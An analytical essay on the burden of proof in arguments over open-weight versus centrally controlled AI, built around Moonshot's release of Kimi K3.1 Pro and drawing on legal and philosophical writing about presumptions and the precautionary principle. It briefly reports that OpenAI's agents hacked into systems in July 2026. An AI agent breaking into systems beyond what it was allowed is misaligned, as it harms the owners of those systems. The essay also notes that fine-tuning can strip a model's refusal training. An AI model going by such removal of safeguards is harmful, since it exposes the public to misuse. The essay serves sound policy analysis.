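# The burden of proof in arguments for centralised control of powerful AI

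## The dispute over access to powerful AI

Supporters of centralised control of AI argue that the most capable models could do so much harm in the wrong hands that a few companies or governments should decide who may build or use them. Their opponents want most people and organisations to have access to capable models. Some opponents reply that nobody has shown the danger to be real, and others that the few who would hold the control are the greater danger. Much of the dispute is therefore about which side has to prove its case. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof, and the side that carries it loses if its case fails. Where the burden falls matters a great deal here because the worst harms that both sides fear lie in the future.

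In practice, the disagreement is over whether a company that has trained a highly capable model, or a government deciding for it, should let anyone download the model. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, into its own apps and promised to release it for download by 4 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot said it had first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. In the company's own test of attacking real software flaws, the released version completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. In early November Moonshot published the model's files on Hugging Face,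 a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

One can look at those three numbers and see a company that gave up real capability for the sake of safety. One can also see a company that handed every hacker with enough computing power a tool that solves more than twice as many of those tasks as the last one. (Anyone who takes the second view has to deal with a fourth number: by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%.)

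### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The files contain the model's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers, which training adjusts like dials until the system can predict and then generate text. These numbers, about three trillion in Kimi K3.1 Pro, store much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

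Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer runs and can monitor or switch off. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model from 23 October until Moonshot published its weights in November. Publication didn't change the model's abilities, but it meant that Moonshot could not monitor or switch off copies that other people ran.

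The most obvious difference is that people who hold a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, this lets people adapt existing models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, even if they could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which explains why Moonshot made its cuts in the training data. The report states that removing harmful examples before training can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. However, *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article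 on the debate, mentions a recent preprint that found no current method withstands every tampering attack.

Companies can monitor how people use closed models. Anthropic, the American company behind the closed Claude models, runs automated systems that screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down an account. Nobody screens requests to an open model running on a user's own machine, and for some users that is the main reason to choose one. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident planning a protest, whose questions to a closed service end up on a company's servers, where a government can ask for them. Screening also gets in the way of legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents hacked into systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the incident because its questions set off the closed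 models' security filters.

The last difference is that nobody can take published weights back. A hosting site can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual troublemakers, but a determined person will find another copy or already have one. Developers also cannot make everyone use a repaired version. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who on the whole favour openness, gave an example in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* When people used a Microsoft image generator to make fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed the model for everyone. The makers of an open image generator could not have done so, since users can remove any guardrails a new version adds or keep using the old one.

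The contrast between open-weight and closed models is a little less sharp than the definitions suggest. Running a downloaded model of three trillion parameters requires specialised hardware, owned or rented, and Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists want. Publishers of weights also attach licences. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that the licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by running the model for others, and that courts have yet to test many such terms. Such licences are one reason to avoid the phrase "open source", which properly implies free use and, on Lambert's definition, published training data and code. Closed models, in turn, can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, but they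 cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Degrees of access and degrees of control

Bengio and colleagues place developers' options for sharing a model on a scale, from models that outsiders cannot access to models published with their weights, training data and code. Release to vetted users is near the closed end.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
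|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything |
| Vetted users | Use the model, if the developer has chosen them | Choose the users, watch them, end their access |
| Public app | Type requests into the developer's own product | Screen requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Build the model into their own software | The same |
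| API with fine-tuning | Train the model further on the developer's servers | The same, and refuse a training job |
| Open weights | Download, run, modify and pass on the model | Set licence terms; publish a newer version |
| Weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | The same |

A developer can move along this scale over time. Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and reaches larger groups as evidence of its safety builds up. Moonshot's early-access period was a very short staged release. But a developer can reverse these steps only until it releases the model's weights openly, so most of the argument is about open weights.

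Debates about powerful AI easily confuse access, meaning who can use a model, with control, meaning who decides that. Under the loosest form of control, each company decides for itself. This was still roughly the case in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues described most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements. A government that wants more control can require developers to test their models and report the results, but still let them decide whether to release. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability. The strictest form is a single project, run or supervised by one government or a group of them, with everyone else barred from building models of that class.

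The two scales can combine in ways that neither camp tends to consider. A licensing authority could approve the publication of a model's weights. A company can also keep its best model to itself without being legally required to, and if only a few companies can afford to build such models, the result is a kind of centralised control that no legislature chose.

### What each side claims

The strongest form of the argument for centralised control is that once a model is good enough to help one person do large-scale damage, everyone's safety depends on the worst-intentioned person who has a copy, and publishing the weights gives that person a copy permanently. On this view, such models must stay where somebody can monitor their use and switch them off, and that decision must come before a disaster because it would be useless afterwards.

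Critics of broad access sometimes miss that the case for it is also about safety. If only a few companies or governments hold the most powerful AI, everyone else depends on their competence and goodwill and has no independent way to check either. Wide access lets defenders, researchers and ordinary citizens find flaws, build protections and resist abuse. It also helps avoid a concentration of power that would be very hard to reverse.

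People support open models for various reasons. Lambert's list includes scientific progress, an older belief in users' freedom, and investors' wish to protect the companies they have funded. Worry about concentrated power comes up most often, though. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that it was perhaps the biggest danger of all. In an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called preventing it the clearest argument for open models.

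Few leading figures defend either position without qualification. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter supporting open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The disagreement is therefore about who decides which models have dangerous capabilities, and on what evidence.

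The dispute is hard to settle because each side's case rests on a prediction. Advocates of control predict that some future model will help attackers more than defenders can offset, and that whoever holds control will contain the danger without abusing the position. Advocates of access predict that defenders with good models will keep up, and that concentrated control would end in abuse or in some failure that outsiders could not detect. Nobody can check these predictions yet. A year without catastrophe after one model's release is weak evidence about a much more capable successor, and a few years of decent behaviour by a handful of companies is weak evidence about how they would behave with far more power. Waiting for certainty isn't neutral, because the evidence can come only from publishing a model or from giving a small group exclusive control.

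### Where things stood in December 2026

The best closed models are months ahead of the best open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

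Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills alone, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In February, Bengio and colleagues could say only that the gap was under a year, and they, like Hedlin, describe it as narrowing. Raschka's figures show this less clearly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. These are launch-day lags for a few selected models, so they can't settle the trend, but they can fairly be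 read as showing a lag of two to six months with no obvious direction.

A single figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones also hides large differences between tasks. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) reports scores for both kinds of model. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, Amazon's open model Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. Amazon wrote the second test and its own model came first among the open ones, so the ranking of the open models calls for caution. The gap between open and closed models is more believable, because Amazon had no motive to exaggerate it. The previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 7.3 and 5.7 on the same tasks, so the leading open models trail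 by many points but by less than one model generation.

These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the best downloadable model and the strongest model in existence could therefore be larger than they show, and outsiders cannot measure it.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In September Hedlin wrote that most of the capable ones were from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, was still about three months behind Moonshot's model on Raschka's measure. Any other government that wants to keep such models out of circulation therefore has to deal with publishers it does not control. In the summer of 2026, American officials considered barring US companies from using Chinese open models. Mozilla reports that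 by September the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. In July China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in the same speech for openness and for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance them.

### Three separate questions

Moonshot's decision raises at least three questions about access, though people on both sides tend to argue as if there were only one. The first is whether Moonshot should have had to show that publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro was acceptably safe, or whether anyone who wanted to stop it should have had to show that it was dangerous. The second is how strong the evidence must be, given that the feared harm had not happened. A company's in-house test might be enough, or it might take independent trials or a documented attack. The third is what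 policy follows once somebody has met the burden of proof. Proof that a model is dangerous could support withholding its weights, releasing it in stages, spending heavily on defence, or handing the decision to a public authority, and these policies would distribute power very differently.

Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers but accepts light evidence may approve the same releases as someone who puts it on the regulator and demands heavy evidence. Two people can also agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether only a few companies or governments should have it.

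## What a burden of proof is

A burden of proof determines which side loses if an argument is inconclusive. To state one in full, you have to specify the claim at issue, which side must support it, how strong that support must be, and what happens if that side falls short. Someone who says "the burden is on the developers", for example, has specified only the side.

The Latin name, *onus probandi*, comes from Roman law. The accuser had to state a case and argue for it before the defender had to reply, according to *I Don't* (2002), a conference paper that relies on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Lawyers still use the phrase in that sense. People also apply it to ordinary conversation and to decisions they must make while the facts are in doubt. A rule that makes sense in one of these settings can be unreasonable in another.

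### In conversation

In conversation, anyone who asserts something should support it if asked. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) defined the burden as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. That strength varies considerably. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) gives the example that nobody normally has to prove that dinosaurs are extinct, but anyone who denies it should expect questions. The paper treats most such burdens as rules of thumb for efficient discussion, like the rule that people answer questions when asked.

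They also distinguish having evidence from having to produce it. A foreign visitor to the United States may need a visa throughout their stay but has to show it only occasionally, such as at an airport. Similarly, a company that believes its model is safe needs good grounds for that belief even if nobody is entitled to see them.

The burden of proof also depends on whether someone asserts a claim or merely doubts the opposite one. When both parties have a standpoint, each must defend their own, as van Eemeren and Houtlosser argue in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002). Someone who says only that Moonshot's critics have not shown Kimi K3.1 Pro to be dangerous does not have to show that it is safe, unless they go on to claim that it is. People can easily move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

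### In law

Courts split the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to avoid losing by default. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. In 1981 the US Supreme Court applied this split to job discrimination. Once an employee has made an initial case, the employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason for its decision, but the employee still has to persuade the court that the employer discriminated. The burden of production can therefore pass to the other side during a trial while the burden of persuasion stays where it was.

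How convinced the court must be depends on the kind of case. In American civil suits, the usual standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. Courts often require "clear and convincing" evidence to accept an accusation of fraud or to deport somebody. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. This standard has no official number, but *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), an economic analysis, uses 95% as an illustration. Kaplow also finds that textbooks barely justify the 50% line in civil cases, and suspects that it appeals to people largely because no other number stands out.

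The standard of proof determines how much it matters who has the burden. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would do serious harm if its developer released it. If the standard is more likely than not, the regulator allows the release wherever the burden lies, because opponents can't show that harm is likely and the developer can show that it is unlikely. If the standard is 95%, neither side can meet it, so the model is released if opponents have the burden and withheld if the developer has it. At that standard, who has the burden decides the outcome whenever the chance of harm is between 5% and 95%, whereas under the more-likely-than-not standard it matters only when the chance is exactly 50%.

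According to the textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018), courts assign burdens based on policy, who possesses the evidence and what is probable. These considerations can conflict. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) compares income tax with used cars. Taxpayers have to prove their own income because they keep the records. The seller of a used car knows it far better than the buyer does, but the buyer usually has to find its faults, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet and the buyer has a motive to look.

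### Presumptions

The side without the burden of proof has a presumption in its favour. The usual starting point for the theory is still Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836), a handbook of argument by an English churchman. Whately described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a position stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that this has nothing to do with probability. When a court presumes a prisoner innocent, it means only that the accusers have to make their case first. The court does not take his innocence for granted, or it would let him go at once, and it does not suppose that most people who come to trial are innocent.

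Whately compared an arguer who has the presumption to soldiers in a fortress, who may hold it easily but lose if they march out to fight in the open. For example, someone who answers a baseless accusation with proofs of innocence, when a flat denial would do, can end up looking guilty. He also warned that people who have always had the presumption on their side may never have asked why they hold their view, and may then be too impressed by the first clever objection.

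Whately listed several presumptions, some of which conflict. One favours existing institutions, because he held that change is not good in itself and that whoever demands it should show cause. Another treats every book as harmless until something is proved against it. A third counts against restrictions, even long-established ones, because he considered every restriction an evil in itself, which its defenders must show to be necessary. A law requiring a licence to publish a model's weights would be both a change and a restriction, so the first and third presumptions would count against it. But publishing a model more capable than any now in circulation is also a change, and Whately gives no way to decide which change has to be justified.

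### Acting without believing

A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, and the jurors don't have to change their minds to do so. They decide how to treat the defendant without deciding what happened. Dare and Kingsbury write that courts act as if the accused were innocent without taking a position on whether that is true. In their example, police searched Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign to reform New Zealand's marijuana laws, and found marijuana in a pocket. The judge ruled that the search was unreasonable, refused to admit the evidence and dismissed the charge. This did not require anyone to believe that Fowlie had no marijuana.

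Burdens of proof also arise outside the courtroom. Suppose a handyman comes to clean the gutters of a two-storey house, finds that his ladder is too short, and is offered the owner's. He should have good reason to think the ladder safe before he climbs it, but he can refuse it without any reason to think it unsafe. Aijaz and colleagues, who borrow the example from Dare and Kingsbury, explain this difference by how bad each mistake would be, since a fall is much worse than a dirty gutter. They contrast the handyman with a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. A wrong turn either way would be equally bad, so neither direction has a burden that the other lacks, and the driver should follow the better evidence.

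The precautionary principle, in its stronger forms, turns the handyman's caution into a rule for whole societies. Most people who talk about the burden of proof in AI also have something like the ladder example in mind, whichever side they are on. Someone who fears a pandemic sees releasing the weights as the dangerous climb, while someone who fears a permanent monopoly on powerful AI sees handing control to a few that way. The example can't settle their disagreement, because it works only when everyone already agrees which mistake is worse.

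### Whether beliefs carry burdens at all

On one sceptical view, it is nearly always a mistake to talk about a burden of proof outside settings such as courts. If people only want to know whether something is true, they should weigh the evidence without giving either side a head start. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model could guide an amateur through a dangerous procedure. The model then passes a test that a model with this ability would be four times as likely to pass as one without it. The odds move from 1 to 4 to even, so the researcher should now put the chance at 50%, and no rule about the burden of proof could make that estimate better or worse.

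Dare and Kingsbury defend a version of this view, using the history of ulcer research to illustrate what goes wrong when scientists ignore it. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that a bacterium caused them. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 papers submitted for its meeting that year, and Marshall's was one of them. A controlled trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the doctors for treating the acid theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence could dislodge.

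They then make a concession that I think matters more than the story.

The existing treatment healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, while the first widely used antibiotic had unpleasant ones. A doctor in 1985 could reasonably have thought that bacteria probably caused ulcers and still wanted stronger proof before changing a prescription.

The main reply to the sceptic is that people often have to act before the evidence is in. Walton ties the burden of proof to situations where someone must choose a course of action and even probable knowledge will arrive too late. A group may also have to act while its members disagree. Three board members may each reason well and still put the chance of serious harm at 10%, 40% and 70%, but the weights must be either available for download or not. The board therefore needs to settle beforehand what happens if its members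 cannot agree. Otherwise, whoever holds the weights can do as they like by default.

Kaplow raises a harder objection. When officials grant licences or approve drugs, he argues, they should reason as a doctor does about surgery, weighing how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. An official who did this properly would need a default only to break exact ties. That seems right when people agree on the probabilities and the values. Burdens of proof matter most when people agree on neither, because somebody still has to gather the evidence and pay for it, and somebody has to wait in the meantime.

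### Arguments from ignorance

Logicians call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. Both forms appear in arguments about AI: "nobody has shown that this model is dangerous, so it is safe", and "nobody has shown that it is safe, so it is dangerous". Anyone who accepted both forms could conclude that an untested model is both safe and dangerous.

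Some arguments of this shape are still good. Walton imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no sign that a man called Bob is a spy. We can tentatively conclude that he isn't, because a thorough search would probably have found something. The strength of that conclusion depends on how good the search was. Suppose the chance that Bob is a spy was 50% to begin with, and that investigators never accuse the innocent. A clean report lowers the chance to about 9% if they catch nine spies in ten, but only to about 47% if they catch one in ten. A clean safety test of an AI model should be judged the same way, so it is weak evidence of safety if the developer spent only a weekend looking for problems.

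In Walton's other good case, by contrast, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, and handles it as if it were. His caution is sensible because a mistake could be fatal, but he has learned nothing about the gun, and it would be absurd for him to say afterwards that he had found it to be loaded. The second AI argument is sound only if it likewise concludes that we should treat the model as dangerous for now. A government that holds a model back on those grounds cannot later cite its own decision as evidence that the model is dangerous.

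People on both sides also demand that their opponents prove a negative. No developer can show that nobody will ever misuse a model, and no government can show that none of its successors will ever abuse control over one. An opponent who sets such a standard has already decided the question, because no evidence could meet it. Narrower negatives can be shown. For example, a developer can show that a model gave no measurable help to a given number of novices in a trial of a given length. So it usually helps to ask which negative the other side wants proved, and for what range of people, tasks and time.

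### Shifting the burden

The burden moves legitimately when one side has given enough evidence to need an answer. A speaker can also shift it by a trick. In Walton's example, a politician asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks", and the minister replies that the government is doing its best to retrain people. The minister has accepted without objection that the cuts are savage, which the questioner should have had to show.

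Questions about AI can also presuppose what needs to be proved. "Why do you want to give every terrorist a virologist?" presupposes that the model has a virologist's skills and that terrorists would not get those skills any other way. "Why should three companies decide what humanity may think?" presupposes that restricting the weights of a few models gives those companies that power. In each case, the better answer begins by asking the questioner to justify the presupposition.

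A less obvious tactic is to leave the burden where it is and raise the standard whenever somebody meets it. A critic asks for a test of the model's abilities, then for a trial with real people, then for an actual attack. Each request may be fair, since tests do exaggerate and trials are artificial. The critic gives the tactic away by refusing to say in advance what would be enough. A regulator does the same by answering every test that finds no problem with a request for another.

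### Taking "too dangerous to release" apart

The sentence "this model is too dangerous to release" contains at least seven claims, each with its own burden of proof. Whoever says it asserts everything in the left-hand column of this table. Supporters of release can doubt these claims without offering evidence, but they often make the assertions in the right-hand column, and they need evidence for those.

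| Asserted by whoever says the sentence | Often asserted by supporters of release |
|---|---|
| The model can do serious damage, or help people do it | Its test scores exaggerate what it can do in practice |
| Some people have the will and the other means to use it that way | Such people are very rare, or lack something the model cannot supply |
| They would do more harm than they can with what is already available | An equally capable model is already in circulation |
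| Safeguards and defenders would not prevent most of the added harm | Defenders who have the model will keep up |
| Withholding the model would prevent that harm | Somebody else will soon publish one like it |
| The harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost and the dangers of leaving the model with a few | The benefits are greater, or concentrated control is worse |
| The remaining risk is more than people should have to accept | A free society should tolerate this much risk |

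Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are relevant to only two or three of these rows. Its score on the hacking test is evidence of what the model can do, and the slightly higher score for DeepSeek's open model is evidence of what attackers already had. Neither score is much evidence of whether defenders can cope. No test could establish the last row, which is a judgement about how much risk people should have to live with. Whoever makes that judgement is also claiming, usually without saying so, to be entitled to make it for others.

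A long list of claims is hard to prove as a whole. Someone who is 85% sure of each of the first five, and treats them as independent, should be only 44% sure that all five are true. The true figure would be higher because the claims are not really independent. For example, a model that can do enormous damage is also more likely to add to what attackers already have. Lawyers call the general problem the conjunction paradox, because a plaintiff can prove every element to the civil standard and still have a case that is probably false as a whole. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, avoids the paradox by replacing the fixed 50% threshold with a ratio of the two sides' probabilities. On that approach, a critic's complete account with a probability of 44% would beat a supporter's rival account, such as the claim that defenders will keep up, with a probability of 20%.

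A critic who is only 44% sure that a model is too dangerous to release should not state it as fact. But a 44% chance of a catastrophe would be an excellent reason to wait, and "we should not release this yet" is much easier to defend. The critic then has to show only that the chance of serious harm is high enough, and the downsides of delay small enough, to justify waiting. The critic should also say what evidence would end the wait.

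## Who should have to prove their case

Unlike courts, the public debate over AI has no settled rules about which side must prove what, so people tend to choose whichever rule puts the burden of proof on their opponents. Five rules come up repeatedly, and they can place the burden on opposite sides in a dispute over the same AI model.

### Five rules for placing the burden

Many people put the burden on whoever wants to change existing arrangements. Whately defended this rule because change is not good in itself. The rule also saves effort, since a society that had to justify all its arrangements afresh would get little else done. Supporters of open models have their own version. According to a newsletter from Discourse Magazine, history has been a better guide to new technologies than abstract reasoning, so critics who think history is a poor guide to AI have to show why. But people already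 favour the status quo too much, and a formal presumption against change would reinforce that bias. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, points out that people dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, so they worry about what they might lose from a change and overlook what they lose by not changing.

Another rule puts the burden on whoever would restrict liberty. It draws on the harm principle, which says roughly that a government may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. The rule's best-known defender in technology policy is Adam Thierer, an American analyst who wants people to be free to try new technologies without asking permission. But harm to others is what people who want to restrict powerful models say they fear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how some philosophers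 widen the exception for such harm, arguing that if a possible harm is grave enough and scientifically plausible, a government may restrict liberty even when nobody can say how probable the harm is.

Most of us also expect anyone who exposes others to danger to justify doing so. The people in danger usually haven't agreed to it, and they may get little in return. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Bengio complains that AI companies can profit from a risk that everyone bears. However, restrictions expose people to danger too. A ban on capable open models, for example, would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate the break-ins of July 2026.

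Developers usually know more about their models than anyone else does, which suggests giving the burden to whoever holds the evidence. The encyclopedia credits Alessandra Arcuri with the further point that a company whose product counts as safe until proven otherwise may deliberately avoid finding out whether it is. These are good reasons to give developers the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence. Moonshot, for example, could test Kimi K3.1 Pro more easily than a regulator could, so it should run the tests. But it doesn't follow that Moonshot should also bear the burden of persuasion, which would mean losing if the results are unclear.

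The remaining rule puts the burden of proof on the side whose mistaken defeat would do less damage. Prosecutors have to prove their case because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. When a regulator screens chemicals, missing a poison may be worse than raising a false alarm, so the manufacturer has to prove that its product is safe. The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, connects this rule with an older argument about science, that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be. This is in principle the best of the five rules, and the others are mostly rough guides to it, but it works only when people agree which mistake is worse.

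### One release, five answers

Here is what the rules imply about Moonshot's decision to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| The burden is on whoever... | For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that means... |
|---|---|
| would change existing arrangements | opponents of release, if the arrangement is that developers decide for themselves; Moonshot, if it is the set of models already in circulation |
| would restrict liberty | opponents of release |
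| imposes risk on others | Moonshot, unless withholding the model also puts people at risk |
| holds the evidence | Moonshot, at least for producing test results |
| would do less damage by losing mistakenly | Moonshot, if misuse is the worse danger; opponents of release, if concentrated control is |

Only the rule about evidence leads to an answer that both sides should be able to accept. The rules about liberty and risk contradict each other, and each seems obviously right to people who are thinking of only one kind of victim.

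The rule that whoever proposes a change must justify it is hard to apply, because "the status quo" can mean the law, the models that people can already download, or the trend. If it means the trend, holding a model back is the change, since people expect open models to keep following closed ones.

Even when people agree on what "the status quo" means, it will have changed by the time they finish arguing. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which performed within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. Kimi K3 followed in July, and by late October K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's rival model had each more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's hacking test. K3.1 Pro would have seemed a drastic change compared with K3, but no change at all compared with DeepSeek's model. A rule that puts the burden of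 proof only on large changes also has a loophole, because ten developers who each improve slightly on the last release could together make a very large change without any of them having to prove anything.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known attempt to settle such questions in advance comes from environmental law. In 1992, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible threats to the environment. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science had not fully established cause and effect, and put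 the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They also wanted an open and democratic process that involved the people affected and covered every alternative, including doing nothing.

The Rio wording is weak because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and does not say who has to prove what. Turner and Hartzell (2004) note in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a company could take no precautions and still comply, as long as it did not give uncertainty as its reason. The Wingspread wording assigns the burden of proof but sets no standard for meeting it, and as Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what the side with the burden must show. Critics often assume that side must prove the activity perfectly safe. According to the encyclopedia, this is a misconception, and most defenders want proof only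 up to some threshold.

Sunstein uses a scale from the legal scholar Richard Stewart to show how much the principle can vary. The right-hand column applies the scale to open-weight models.

| Version | Rule | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out regulation | A government may act before there has been a disaster |
| Margin of safety | Keep activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Publish only models that score well short of dangerous levels |
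| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Remove hazardous training data, as Moonshot did, or show that this is unnecessary |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Withhold the weights until the developer has made that case |

Only the last two versions make the developer prove anything. A developer that fails to do so must add safeguards under one version and cannot publish under the other. People who say they favour "precaution" for AI could mean either.

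### Two objections to the strong forms

Sunstein accepts the weak forms of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism that some people need to hear, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll wanted no costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. He objects to the strong form, which requires regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the strong form forbids both.

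This objection applies to the release of a capable open-weight model. Publishing the weights might help an attacker, but withholding them might leave defenders with weaker tools and leave the most powerful systems with a few companies. Both risks are plausible, so a regulator who took the strong form literally could neither allow the release nor stop it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on dangers that come easily to mind and forget the side effects of prevention. Someone who can vividly picture an engineered plague may not think about what a licensing authority would be like after twenty years, and someone who has lived under censorship may overlook the danger of a plague.

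Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. This is a good reply for asbestos, where acting too early would have done little harm compared with acting too late. It helps less with AI, because both sides fear severe and lasting harm.

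The philosopher Neil Manson objects to an even more demanding version, which he calls the catastrophe principle. It holds that the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify precautions. Turner and Hartzell explain his objection by comparing the principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to endless suffering. But there might instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of caution. Mere possibilities can support any side of an argument. For example, publishing an AI model might help somebody start a pandemic, but withholding it might prevent the discovery of a drug that would have stopped one.

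The obvious remedy is to demand some evidence before a danger counts. Turner and Hartzell accept this, but point out that the more evidence the precautionary principle requires, the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was invented for. They also complain that "precautionary measure" can mean not doing the thing at all, making harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, or planning to repair it afterwards. An argument for taking precautions with a model therefore doesn't by itself justify withholding it, since stronger defences against hacking would also be a precaution.

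### How Gardiner and Steel defend precaution

The maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is one way to make precaution exact. On its own, the rule is far too cautious. Someone following it would choose an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5, even if there were only a 1% chance of getting the lower number.

Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) therefore limits maximin to special cases. The encyclopedia lists four conditions for using it: nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about possible gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and those results are realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

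Kimi K3.1 Pro meets some of these conditions. Serious misuse was a realistic fear, and nobody could reliably estimate its probability. But withholding the model would not have guaranteed an acceptable minimum, because people could still get DeepSeek's model, which had a higher hacking score. The conditions would fit much better if a developer were months ahead of every other open model in some dangerous skill. Withholding the weights would then prevent some misuse, at least for a while, and a short delay might do little harm. So Gardiner's principle suits the first model with a dangerous ability better than later ones.

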